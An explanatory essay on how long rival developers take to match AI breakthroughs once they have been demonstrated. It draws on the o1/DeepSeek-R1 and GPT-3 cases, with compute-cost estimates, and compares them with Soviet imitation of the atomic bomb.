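# How quickly rivals reproduce an AI breakthrough once it has been shown to work

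## What a demonstration tells rivals, and how the delay is measured

AI developers often reproduce one another's breakthroughs, but at very different speeds. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched several of o1's test scores, whereas rivals took years to reproduce driverless taxis.

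A demonstration is any public showing that an AI capability exists. The developer may let people use the system, publish a paper on how it works, or post a video and some test results. The first developer to show the capability is the leader, and any developer that produces it later is a follower. A follower has matched the leader once it reaches the performance shown in the leader's demonstration, by any method. Replication is stricter because it requires rebuilding the leader's system by the same method, with nearly the same results. The delay is the time from the leader's demonstration to a follower's match.

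### Some background on language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train one by having it repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous collection of writing and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's answer to o1, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on that scale needs many expensive chips, so access to compute largely determines which developers can reproduce a rival's breakthrough.

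The text-guessing stage produces a base model. Developers then adapt it for conversation or reasoning, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training pushes it towards the ones that earn a reward. A follower that already has a strong base model can copy a leader's technique in this later stage fairly quickly, but one without a strong base model has much more work to do first. DeepSeek's reward-based training needed a model that was already decent at guessing, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains, and the company's base model was.

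Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies commonly do this to get a small version that runs on limited hardware such as a phone (Fortune, 2025). They can also use it to catch up with a competitor, though OpenAI's terms of service forbid this.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare models. Some benchmarks have public questions, which can end up in a model's training data, while others have private ones.

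### What rivals learn, and what they still have to do

Even a video with no explanation shows rivals that the goal is reachable. *Information hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that just knowing a dangerous technology such as a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that someone else tries to build one and succeeds. Epoch AI writes of "four minute mile" effects in AI, named after the running barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954, in which other laboratories see that something works and work hard at doing it too. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive was asked why coding models had suddenly become good, and said that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier to go do it with vigor". He gave this as one of several factors, along with better reasoning, more data and feedback from users.

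A demonstration usually also shows which direction leads to the goal, and this can matter even when nothing about that direction is secret. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard in *Information hazards*. Someone looking for a way to do harm faces a "vast search task" among countless avenues, and pointing at one of them helps. A laboratory choosing among research ideas is in much the same position. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, seems to have helped rivals in this way. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier researched in 2022 for Rethink Priorities, concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for such a model, but lacked the insight that it would be so useful and that enlarging language models brought such predictable gains.

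Rivals may also learn some of the design, data, training steps and settings. Most of this depends on what the leader publishes, but a product on sale also gives clues. For example, Epoch AI judges from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they could plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing all the settings saves a replicator only about 8% of the total compute cost, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%.

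A demonstration that draws customers or headlines also shows whoever controls a rival's budget that the result is worth paying for. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of sponsored computing power and free training software.

None of this gives a follower a working system. It must still find, build or buy compute, data, engineers who can keep a large training run going, and settings that suit its own hardware, and it needs a budget for failed attempts. When Meta set out to replicate GPT-3, the final training run of its model OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million in compute, by Rethink Priorities' estimate, but the whole project, including trial and error, cost about $6 million. Epoch AI finds a similar pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which use much more compute on experiments than on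 final training runs, and concludes that they still have to experiment, whatever they learn from the leaders. Even a follower that knew the entire recipe on the day of release would need a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes would take three months.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory gives an idea a 20% chance of working. Success would be worth 100 and the attempt would cost 30 (all the numbers are invented). The expected gain is 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10, so the laboratory declines. Then a rival demonstrates that the idea works. The laboratory could still fail, since it does not know how the rival did it, but it now gives itself a 70% chance. The expected gain becomes 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 40, so it invests, even though its engineers and chips have not changed.

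In this example, the laboratory invests if it thinks its chance of success is above 30%. A laboratory that already put its chances at 50% would have invested without any demonstration. Evidence of demand can also change the decision, by raising the estimated value of success. With the chance still at 20%, the laboratory would have invested if it had learned that success was worth more than 150.

The laboratory now has to find the method. Say there are five candidates, exactly one of them works, and each takes three months to test. If the laboratory tests them one at a time, the right one is equally likely to turn up on any of the five tries, so the search takes three tries on average, or nine months. If the demonstration rules out three candidates, perhaps because the rival's system answers too quickly to be using them, two remain and the average falls to one and a half tries, or 4.5 months.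 A richer laboratory could test all five at once and finish in three months even without the hint, so the hint would save it money but no time. A hint about direction therefore shortens the wait most for followers that cannot afford to test every candidate at once.

### When the clock starts and stops

A leader may finish a system well before announcing it, then release it to users some months after the announcement. The announcement is the natural starting point for measuring how quickly rivals react, because most rivals know little until then. The leader's head start should be measured from when it finished the system, a date outsiders seldom know. In the conversation with Patrick Collison, Altman's side recalled that about eight months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. A rival that matched GPT-4 a year after its release would therefore have been about twenty months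 behind.

The end point of the delay is just as open to choice. It could be the first similar product, even a worse one, or a match of the scores that the leader originally reported, or a match of whatever the leader offers by then. The choice makes a large difference for GPT-3. DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model, in December 2020 but published its paper only a year later. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. It scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, which Rethink Priorities counts as equally good, though it admits that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper about four months sooner, which gives a second possible starting point.

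| The clock stops when | Delay from OpenAI's paper (May 2020) | Delay from when OpenAI could have published (about January 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes Gopher (December 2020) | 7 months | 11 months |
| DeepMind publishes Gopher (December 2021) | 19 months | 23 months |
| Meta releases OPT-175B (May 2022) | 23 months | 27 months |

People who agree on every event could therefore put the rivals' delay anywhere from 7 to 27 months, depending on how they measure it.

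If catching up means matching the leader's current system, a follower may never do it, because the leader keeps improving. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason. (An open, or open-weight, model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download; a closed model can be used only through its developer's service.) Benchmark scores can also make a follower look closer than it is. DeepSeek-R1 is a standard example of a fast match, yet it did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. That is too sweeping to take literally, but usefulness to paying customers is a reasonable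 test of whether a rival has caught up, and a rival can meet it much later than it matches a benchmark score.

To avoid relying on a single case, *How far behind are open models* measures the delay on 17 benchmarks, most of them with a threshold at every five percentage points. For each threshold, it counts the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so. The preview of o1 came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, so the delay is 4.3 months for any threshold where they were the first closed and open-weight models to cross. By this method, the open-weight models of 2026 are roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The analysts suspect that open-weight developers train towards the public tests or fail to filter them out of their data, which would mean the public figure understates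 the delay.

A gap can be measured only after the follower has caught up, so the analysts assign each gap to the date on which that happened. The result shows how old the closed models matched by today's best open-weight models are, not how long followers will need to match today's closed models, which is what people usually want to know.

The measured delay also depends on which followers are counted. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The two averages cover different periods as well as different companies, so the three-month difference between them means very little.

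A six-month lead doesn't necessarily mean the leader could stop for six months and stay ahead, though people also tend to read a delay that way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on international agreements to restrain AI, distinguishes "calendar lag", the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from "catch-up time", the number of months the leader could halt and remain ahead. In the paper's model, knowledge spreading from the leader closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, on top of the follower's own progress. With that help, a follower may cover in four months what took the leader six, but a follower short of compute may need longer than the leader did.

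### Why the delay is not the time saved

The time saved is how much later the follower would have arrived had there been no demonstration. Nobody can observe it, since it depends on events that did not happen, and it can differ greatly from the delay. The invented laboratory starts right after the demonstration and finishes in 4.5 months, which is its delay. Suppose that without the demonstration it would have waited two years, until cheaper chips brought the cost below 20, and then searched for nine months. It would have finished after 33 months, so the demonstration saved it 28.5 months. Suppose also that a second laboratory was already working on the same idea and was two months from finishing when the rival went public. Its delay is two months, but the demonstration saved it no time.

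The second laboratory is a case of parallel development, where two developers reach the same result independently, so a short delay between them is not evidence of imitation. Even insiders have trouble telling parallel development from imitation. Altman said in the same conversation with Patrick Collison that OpenAI had wondered a lot about why several companies crossed the threshold in coding at the same time.

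Before GPT-3, OpenAI published work on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size, data and compute. Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, estimates that if OpenAI had published neither, about six months would have passed before anyone else discovered one or the other, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is an informed guess, and the range is wide enough that publication may have hardly mattered or may have saved rivals a year and a half. The estimate also combines two different events, because a laboratory that had discovered only the scaling laws would still have had to build the model.

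Distillation also makes the delay harder to interpret, because it can speed up a follower that learned little from the demonstration itself. Shortly after R1 appeared, Fortune relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to help train it. If DeepSeek did, some of its speed came from access to a competitor's product rather than from the news that reasoning models worked. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he cannot be completely sure whether it did, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggest the recipe works well enough without OpenAI's outputs. Distillation can also happen by accident. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge, as Science News reports, that the web text in their training data may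 have included some written by other companies' models. Epoch AI calls the evidence on the size of the effect patchy and guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute.

Published papers, datasets and software also complicate the count, because they reach every laboratory, often before the demonstration. If the leader and the follower were both building on the same earlier work, the follower would have been quick anyway. Epoch AI lists gossip and researchers changing employers among the ways knowledge moves between laboratories, but neither leaves much of a public trace. Leaks and espionage leave even less, and Rethink Priorities set them aside in 2022 because they did not seem to have played a part up to then. The most useful evidence is usually a dated record of what the follower was doing before the demonstration. A project already under way suggests parallel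 development, while an abrupt change of plan in the weeks after the demonstration suggests that it prompted the work.

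## Evidence from before AI: the atomic bomb and industrial imitation

In the autumn of 1945, Americans were arguing about whether they could keep the method of making an atomic bomb secret. In a statement quoted in Time's *Heads Up*, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group of scientists who had worked on the bomb, said the "greatest secret" was "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully", which the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already revealed. The group said other countries should be able to make a bomb in two to five years. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

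Stalin's government received word in 1941 that a bomb was possible and did very little about it. This is a problem for the simple theory, even though its prediction looks good.

### What Moscow knew before Hiroshima

An atomic bomb splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms, and each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei. The reaction explodes only if enough material is in one place, an amount called the critical mass. If that were several tons, no country could build a usable bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes how the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated in 1941 that it was about 10 kilograms. They relied on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England. The same paper led Peierls and a colleague to the calculation that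 got the British government interested. Soviet and British physicists were thus working on the problem in parallel, years before anyone had a bomb to demonstrate.

In July 1941 a British committee reported that an atomic bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium (uranium with a much larger share of the rare form that splits easily) and could be ready within a few years. A Soviet agent got the report to Moscow that October, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer who recalled that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future.

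One Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, concluded that there must be a secret American project, and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Stalin approved a small research project that September. In May 1945 its leaders were still asking for only 400 more people at their main laboratory, and Holloway estimates that the whole project employed at most about 1,000 people.

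On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made building an atomic bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them in mining and construction. Stalin had become willing to spend more, although Soviet physicists had learned little physics in those two weeks. The hypothetical laboratory in the previous section similarly invested after a rival led it to raise its estimate of success.

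It is hard to say how much of this came from learning that a bomb could work. Hiroshima also showed that a bomb could do more damage to a city than the Soviets had expected, and it left a rival as the only country that had one. Stalin may also have decided to speed up the Soviet project before Hiroshima. According to three Soviet memoirs, he said at the Potsdam conference in July, after President Truman hinted at a new weapon, that the project would have to move faster. The evidence fits the Chicago scientists' claim, but it fits Soviet fear of an American monopoly just as well.

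### What the Smyth Report and the spies added

On 12 August 1945 the American government published its official account of how it had made the bomb, written by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth and known as the Smyth Report. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the report described the laboratories and production sites and explained the basic physics. It also said that the Americans had tried five processes for producing the explosive material and that all five had worked, though some only on a small scale.

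The Smyth report, published as the book *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, left out a great deal. Smyth warned in his preface that secrecy had affected the detail and the emphasis. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* adds that he stressed physics at the expense of chemistry, engineering and metallurgy, where much of the practical difficulty lay. Still, the Soviets translated the report quickly and read it closely. Their translation includes a sentence that American editors had cut from a later edition, which admitted that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from running.

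A rival short of money could have used the report to choose one process and ignore the other four. But the Soviet Union pursued several at once, as the Americans had, so the report's help in choosing a process probably saved it little time.

Spies gave the Soviets much of the design for their atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, passed on the implosion method, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates, along with a sketch of the bomb and its important dimensions. He also told the Soviets that plutonium nuclei sometimes split on their own, which complicates the design of a bomb. The Soviets could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium. Khariton told Holloway that they copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

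Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have had a bomb without intelligence about the American one, so the spies saved it roughly two or three years. How much time Hiroshima saved is much harder to estimate. It could well have been more than the spies did, because a project of 1,000 people doing laboratory work was a long way from a bomb.

### Why it still took four years

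In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. A Soviet team had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which the project leader estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Large deposits in eastern Germany turned up only in 1946. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Donald Steury (2005), Soviet ore was often only 1–2% uranium, while the United States controlled nearly all the ore with 50% or more.

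The Soviets still faced engineering problems after they had ore. They had to close their first plutonium-producing reactor for a year, and they got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had originally promised a bomb in 1947. He delivered it two years late, though still fast enough to shock Americans.

The Soviets' head start in knowledge did little to speed up the construction stage. The first American reactor started up on 2 December 1942, and the first American test took place on 16 July 1945, a little over 31 months later. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and the first Soviet test followed about 32 months later, even though the Soviets had the design, the published report and proof that it would all work. Their country was in ruins, and without that help they would probably have been slower than the Americans. But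 the historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, notes that no country since has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, which he puts at three and a half years.

### What American forecasters expected

| Forecaster | When | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Scientists of Chicago | Autumn 1945 | 1947–1950 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
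| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |

On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA repeated its estimate of mid-1953 for a Soviet bomb. Steury attributes the error partly to the agency's use of American experience as its timetable, with no allowance for spying, captured German scientists or the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could work.

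CIA analysts made a larger mistake about uranium. They trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had too little. They also had reports that a chemical plant in eastern Germany was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The calcium was good for extracting uranium metal and had no other plausible use in that quantity. It implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts relied on the surveys. The American timetable was a fairly good guide when they applied it strictly. In June 1947 they assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had just reached the American position of December 1942 and would advance at the American pace. This put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950, less than five months after the actual Soviet test.

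The physicists predicted the timing better than Groves, but Gordin thinks this was partly luck. Groves had said that industry and uranium would hold the Soviets back, and they did. He failed to foresee that Stalin could force a ruined economy to put the bomb ahead of everything else. Forecasting how quickly a rival will follow therefore depends heavily on knowing how much the rival is willing to sacrifice, and whoever is ahead may know very little about that.

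### The German physicists at Farm Hall

From July to December 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a house in the English countryside, and secretly recorded their conversations. Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent physicist in Germany's wartime uranium research, was among them. Europhysics News (2007) reports that listeners translated the recordings into English on the spot, so the argument over what the scientists meant rests largely on a translation. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

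The group had believed it was far ahead of the Allies. When the BBC reported Hiroshima at six o'clock on 6 August, Heisenberg suggested that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. By the nine o'clock news the scientists accepted that the bomb was real and began to discuss how much material it would need. Heisenberg's first answers were confused and put the critical mass far too high. On 14 August, after eight days without a laboratory, he gave his colleagues a lecture with a much better theory of the bomb.

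This could be a pure case of a demonstration redirecting effort, but only if Heisenberg did not already know the answer. The writer Thomas Powers argues that he did, and hid it so that Germany would not build a bomb. If so, Hiroshima taught him nothing about critical mass and only removed his reason for keeping quiet. Gottstein, also sympathetic to Heisenberg, holds that Heisenberg refrained from calculating a precise value for the critical mass and was relieved to escape the moral choice that a feasible bomb would have forced on him. Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* is much harsher, arguing that the internees made up a self-serving story after the news to explain their failure.

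An intermediate explanation, which Holloway mentioned to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, is that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and never tried to work out what one would require. This seems the most plausible one, because his 1939–40 report to the German army had many equations for a reactor but no theory of a bomb, though he had the skill to produce one. If the explanation is right, the news from Hiroshima led him to solve within days a problem he had left alone for years.

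Even so, Germany had lacked much more than a correct critical mass. Another internee, Horst Korsching, said that evening that the Americans were evidently capable of "real cooperation on a tremendous scale", and that this would have been impossible in Germany. The exchange is in Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*.

### How companies learn what their rivals are doing

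The atomic bomb is an extreme case. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his coauthors Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied more ordinary products, comparing the cost and time of imitating each one with those of the original innovation. A ratio of 1 means that the imitator saved nothing. The Soviet bomb's ratio is about 1 for the time from first reactor to first test, but that leaves out anything the Soviets saved before the first reactor by avoiding approaches that didn't work.

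In 1985 Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly technical information leaks. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information on how a new product or process worked within about a year. So if a product takes three years to develop, the firm's rivals will typically know about it long before the launch. The launch can still persuade them to act, as Hiroshima persuaded Stalin, but earlier leaks explain some of the speed that people credit to it.

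These are averages over firms in the early 1980s, and they measure only what rivals knew. A company could learn how a competitor's process worked within a year and still need several more years to build the plant.

### Why software is different

Building accounts for a much smaller share of the delay in AI than it did for the atomic bomb. The Soviets needed 32 months to get from a reactor to a bomb, whereas Epoch AI assumes three months for a new training run. Deciding to try and finding a method therefore make up more of the total delay in AI, and a demonstration shortens both of these stages. This contrast with the bomb holds best for a follower that already has its chips. A follower that must first obtain chips or build data centres is closer to the Soviet position in August 1945.

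Nobody outside the American programme could examine a working bomb, and the Soviets needed spies such as Klaus Fuchs to learn its design. An AI laboratory can often get some comparable information about a rival's model just by being a customer.

The measured delay also depends on how many rivals are trying to catch up. In the late 1940s only the Soviet Union had both the resources and the motive to do so quickly, so the four-year delay describes one country. In AI many companies try at once, and people usually quote the delay for the first to succeed. That delay tends to shrink as more companies try, even if no single company gets faster.

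## GPT-3: seven months to a better model, two years to a replica

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, but its design was familiar. Developers had usually given a language model extra training for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could describe the task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model would often do it without extra training. OpenAI reported strong results on translation, question answering and odder tasks such as unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic.

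Most of this came from scale. Four months earlier, OpenAI had published its scaling laws, which implied that a much larger GPT-2 would be predictably better at guessing text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token of text, where a token is a word or part of one. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

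OpenAI described GPT-3's design and settings in its paper, as was normal then. Ben Cottier argues in *Publication decisions for large language models* that researchers at the leading companies still had a strong incentive to publish such details. OpenAI kept the trained parameters and training software to itself, and outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's online service.

Later models surpassed GPT-3 long ago, and DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 13 times as much training compute. GPT-3 is still a useful case because Cottier's studies for Rethink Priorities follow the rivals' projects in unusual detail. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its parameters for every prediction, and was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP and enough data to roughly follow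 the scaling laws. Seven of the nine qualify. He included the other two, which seemed to be failed attempts at such a model, to learn what had gone wrong. A broader survey up to September 2022 found 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3.

### Gopher and OPT-175B

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was the first to build a better model, Gopher. It had 280 billion parameters, and training it took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice GPT-3's compute. DeepMind trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020, starting a little over five months after OpenAI's paper. In DeepMind's own tests, Gopher beat the best earlier language models, including GPT-3, on 100 tasks, or 81% of the total. Cottier is 90% confident that nobody produced a model better than GPT-3 sooner. He also thinks seven months was unusually fast for such a big jump in compute and engineering, and warns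 against generalising from it.

Between May 2021 and April 2022, the Korean internet company Naver, the Israeli startup AI21 Labs, Microsoft with Nvidia, several Chinese developers and Google announced models similar to GPT-3. None of them seems to have tried to copy GPT-3. Cottier guesses that developers who could have replicated it preferred to make something larger, better or in another language, because a plain copy would attract less attention and be harder to publish. This helps explain why a better model came well before a replica.

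Meta did set out to copy GPT-3, and released its model, OPT-175B, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. OPT-175B had finished training about four months before its release, so the comparison with Gopher is about 19 months to seven.

Meta took only 78 days to get from the start of the project to a trained model, including 33 days of training. The release date implies that the project began around October or November 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI's paper, so most of the delay came before Meta started.

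It's doubtful, though, whether Meta succeeded. OPT-175B only just met Cottier's 2% cut-off, and readers told him that people who had used both models found it much worse. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He told one reader that if he were starting again, he probably wouldn't count it as a successful replication. If it doesn't count, 23 months is only a lower limit on how long a true replica took.

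### Why Meta paid less

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and all the costs are estimates by Rethink Priorities. The totals are less certain than the final-run figures because Cottier assumed, based on intuition and one expert's opinion, that a whole project uses about three times the compute of its final run (2 to 5 times).

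Mansfield's ratio of the imitator's cost to the innovator's was about 0.12 for Meta's total compute. Most of the saving came from better chips, which anyone training a large model in late 2021 could have used, whether or not OpenAI had shown GPT-3. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100. Meta used the newer A100, which rented for a similar price and could be up to six times as efficient. If it was six times as efficient, Meta's final run would have cost about $10 million on the old chips, not far below OpenAI's $12 million. Meta also reported keeping its chips busier, at 47% of their theoretical speed against 21% for GPT-3, though Cottier isn't sure the two companies measured this in the same way.

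In March 2022, DeepMind reported that a smaller model trained on more text could do as well with less compute. The finding would have saved Meta more, but it came too late. By DeepMind's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens should predict text as well as GPT-3. Training it would take 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion, or about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute used for GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the final training run would cost $290,000 ($120,000 to $780,000) for a developer with its own chips. The model would not be a replica of GPT-3, since its design would differ, and even if it predicted text equally well, it might not match GPT-3 on a particular task.

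### Chips first, then engineers

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle for followers. He estimates that compute made up 87% (64% to 98%) of a typical project's combined spending on compute and salaries. Training text was cheap by comparison, with GPT-3's raw dataset costing an estimated $660,000 or so to gather.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, was founded to replicate GPT-3 and had almost no money. It began on chips that Google lent to researchers for free, then moved to chips from CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. It never had enough of them because of CoreWeave's budget and a chip shortage. In January 2022 it finished GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters that performed clearly worse than GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had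 the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier thinks this is overconfident, because a full-sized run would have brought problems the group never had to face, but he still puts the chance at more than 20%. PanGu-α, a Chinese model, also seems to have fallen short of GPT-3 despite its 207 billion parameters, because its developers used too little compute, training it on only about 40 billion tokens.

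Engineering skill comes second in Cottier's ranking. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the best Nvidia chip of the time held 80. Engineers therefore had to divide the model among many chips and keep them working together for weeks, which is a different skill from designing a model. A researcher told Cottier that universities struggled most with hiring people who could do this.

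Money can make up for some lack of skill, and Cottier has a simple formula for how much:

total compute cost = (FLOP in the final run × rental price per FLOP × discount factor × experiment multiplier) ÷ utilisation

The discount factor is the share of the list price that a developer pays for its chips. The experiment multiplier is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, and utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the engineers achieve. At the A100's rental price, GPT-3's compute would cost about $816,000 with perfect utilisation and no experiments. An excellent team that owns its chips (a discount factor of 0.3), reaches 50% utilisation and uses as much compute on experiments as on the final run would pay $816,000 × 0.3 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips at 63% of the list price, reaches 30% utilisation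 and needs five times the final run's compute in total would pay about $8.6 million.

Allowing for other uncertainties, Rethink Priorities concludes that only the top three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 in 2022 on a $2 million budget. With $10 million, four people with two years' experience between them might have done it. Cottier concedes that the formula is crude, and he is about 70% confident in these conclusions.

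Few people with that much experience could get $10 million. Cottier is 85% sure that every publicly known GPT-3-like model in the first two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with universities or governments. Image generators spread faster, and he suspects compute was part of the reason. Stable Diffusion, a rival to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, was trained on newer chips with about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-3.

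### Publicity, sponsors and shared tools

OpenAI did little to publicise GPT-3 at first. Its staff wrote the paper to avoid hype and did not publish the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of the level they would soon reach until 11 July 2020. They peaked in the week of 19 July, after early users of OpenAI's service had posted examples of the model writing working computer code. Most people therefore noticed GPT-3 through the product, seven or eight weeks after the paper that everyone uses as the starting point for measuring the delay. Cottier ranks publicity first among the things that sped up followers, but is very uncertain whether it changed decisions at any particular leading laboratory.

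Some smaller groups relied on sponsored compute. CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free chips because it wanted someone to test its hardware on large language models. French research agencies provided about €3 million of compute for BLOOM, an open-weight model whose development Hugging Face led. In Western countries, such sponsorship helped smaller groups approach the level OpenAI had reached in 2020, but not catch up with the leaders of 2022.

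OpenAI kept its training software private, but this mattered less than it might have because Nvidia released something similar. In September 2019 Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for training large language models, together with a model that closely followed GPT-2. In April 2021 another paper explained how to use Megatron-LM to divide a model among thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all built on it. Black found the program frustrating to extend, but "really fast".

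Cottier calls this kind of accumulation a "diffusion cascade". A closed model's developer holds back some of what others need, and outsiders gradually publish the missing pieces as tools, datasets, smaller models and papers, until somebody can reproduce the model. Failed attempts can contribute too. EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3, but Meta trained OPT-175B partly on The Pile, the free text dataset that EleutherAI had used.

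He also estimates how much time each factor saved or added. Copying OpenAI's published settings saved EleutherAI about one month (zero to three months). The lack of open training code delayed it by about two months (one to six months), and the lack of ready-made datasets by about four weeks (one to ten weeks). Meta had more staff and money, and the lack of open code delayed it by only about two weeks. These estimates are rough, but they make it unlikely that software explains most of Meta's 23 months. Better tools mattered more to groups like EleutherAI, which had fewer engineers to write their own.

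### What Google and DeepMind lacked

Cottier claims that Google and DeepMind had the means to build such a model and lacked only the insight. There is good evidence that Google, at least, had the means. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena that took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, around a third of GPT-3's compute. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources to do it even before OpenAI", but that she couldn't tell whether it would have been a priority.

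"Conviction" fits the evidence better than "insight", which may be too strong. Turc also said that GPT-3's results hadn't surprised researchers, though they were impressive as engineering. OpenAI had published the scaling laws in January 2020. Cottier thinks DeepMind's researchers may have been about as aware of the benefits of scale as OpenAI's, and that OpenAI may just have been more willing to bet on them. A laboratory can know that a larger model would probably be better and still not think it worth several million dollars until a rival builds one and shows what it can do.

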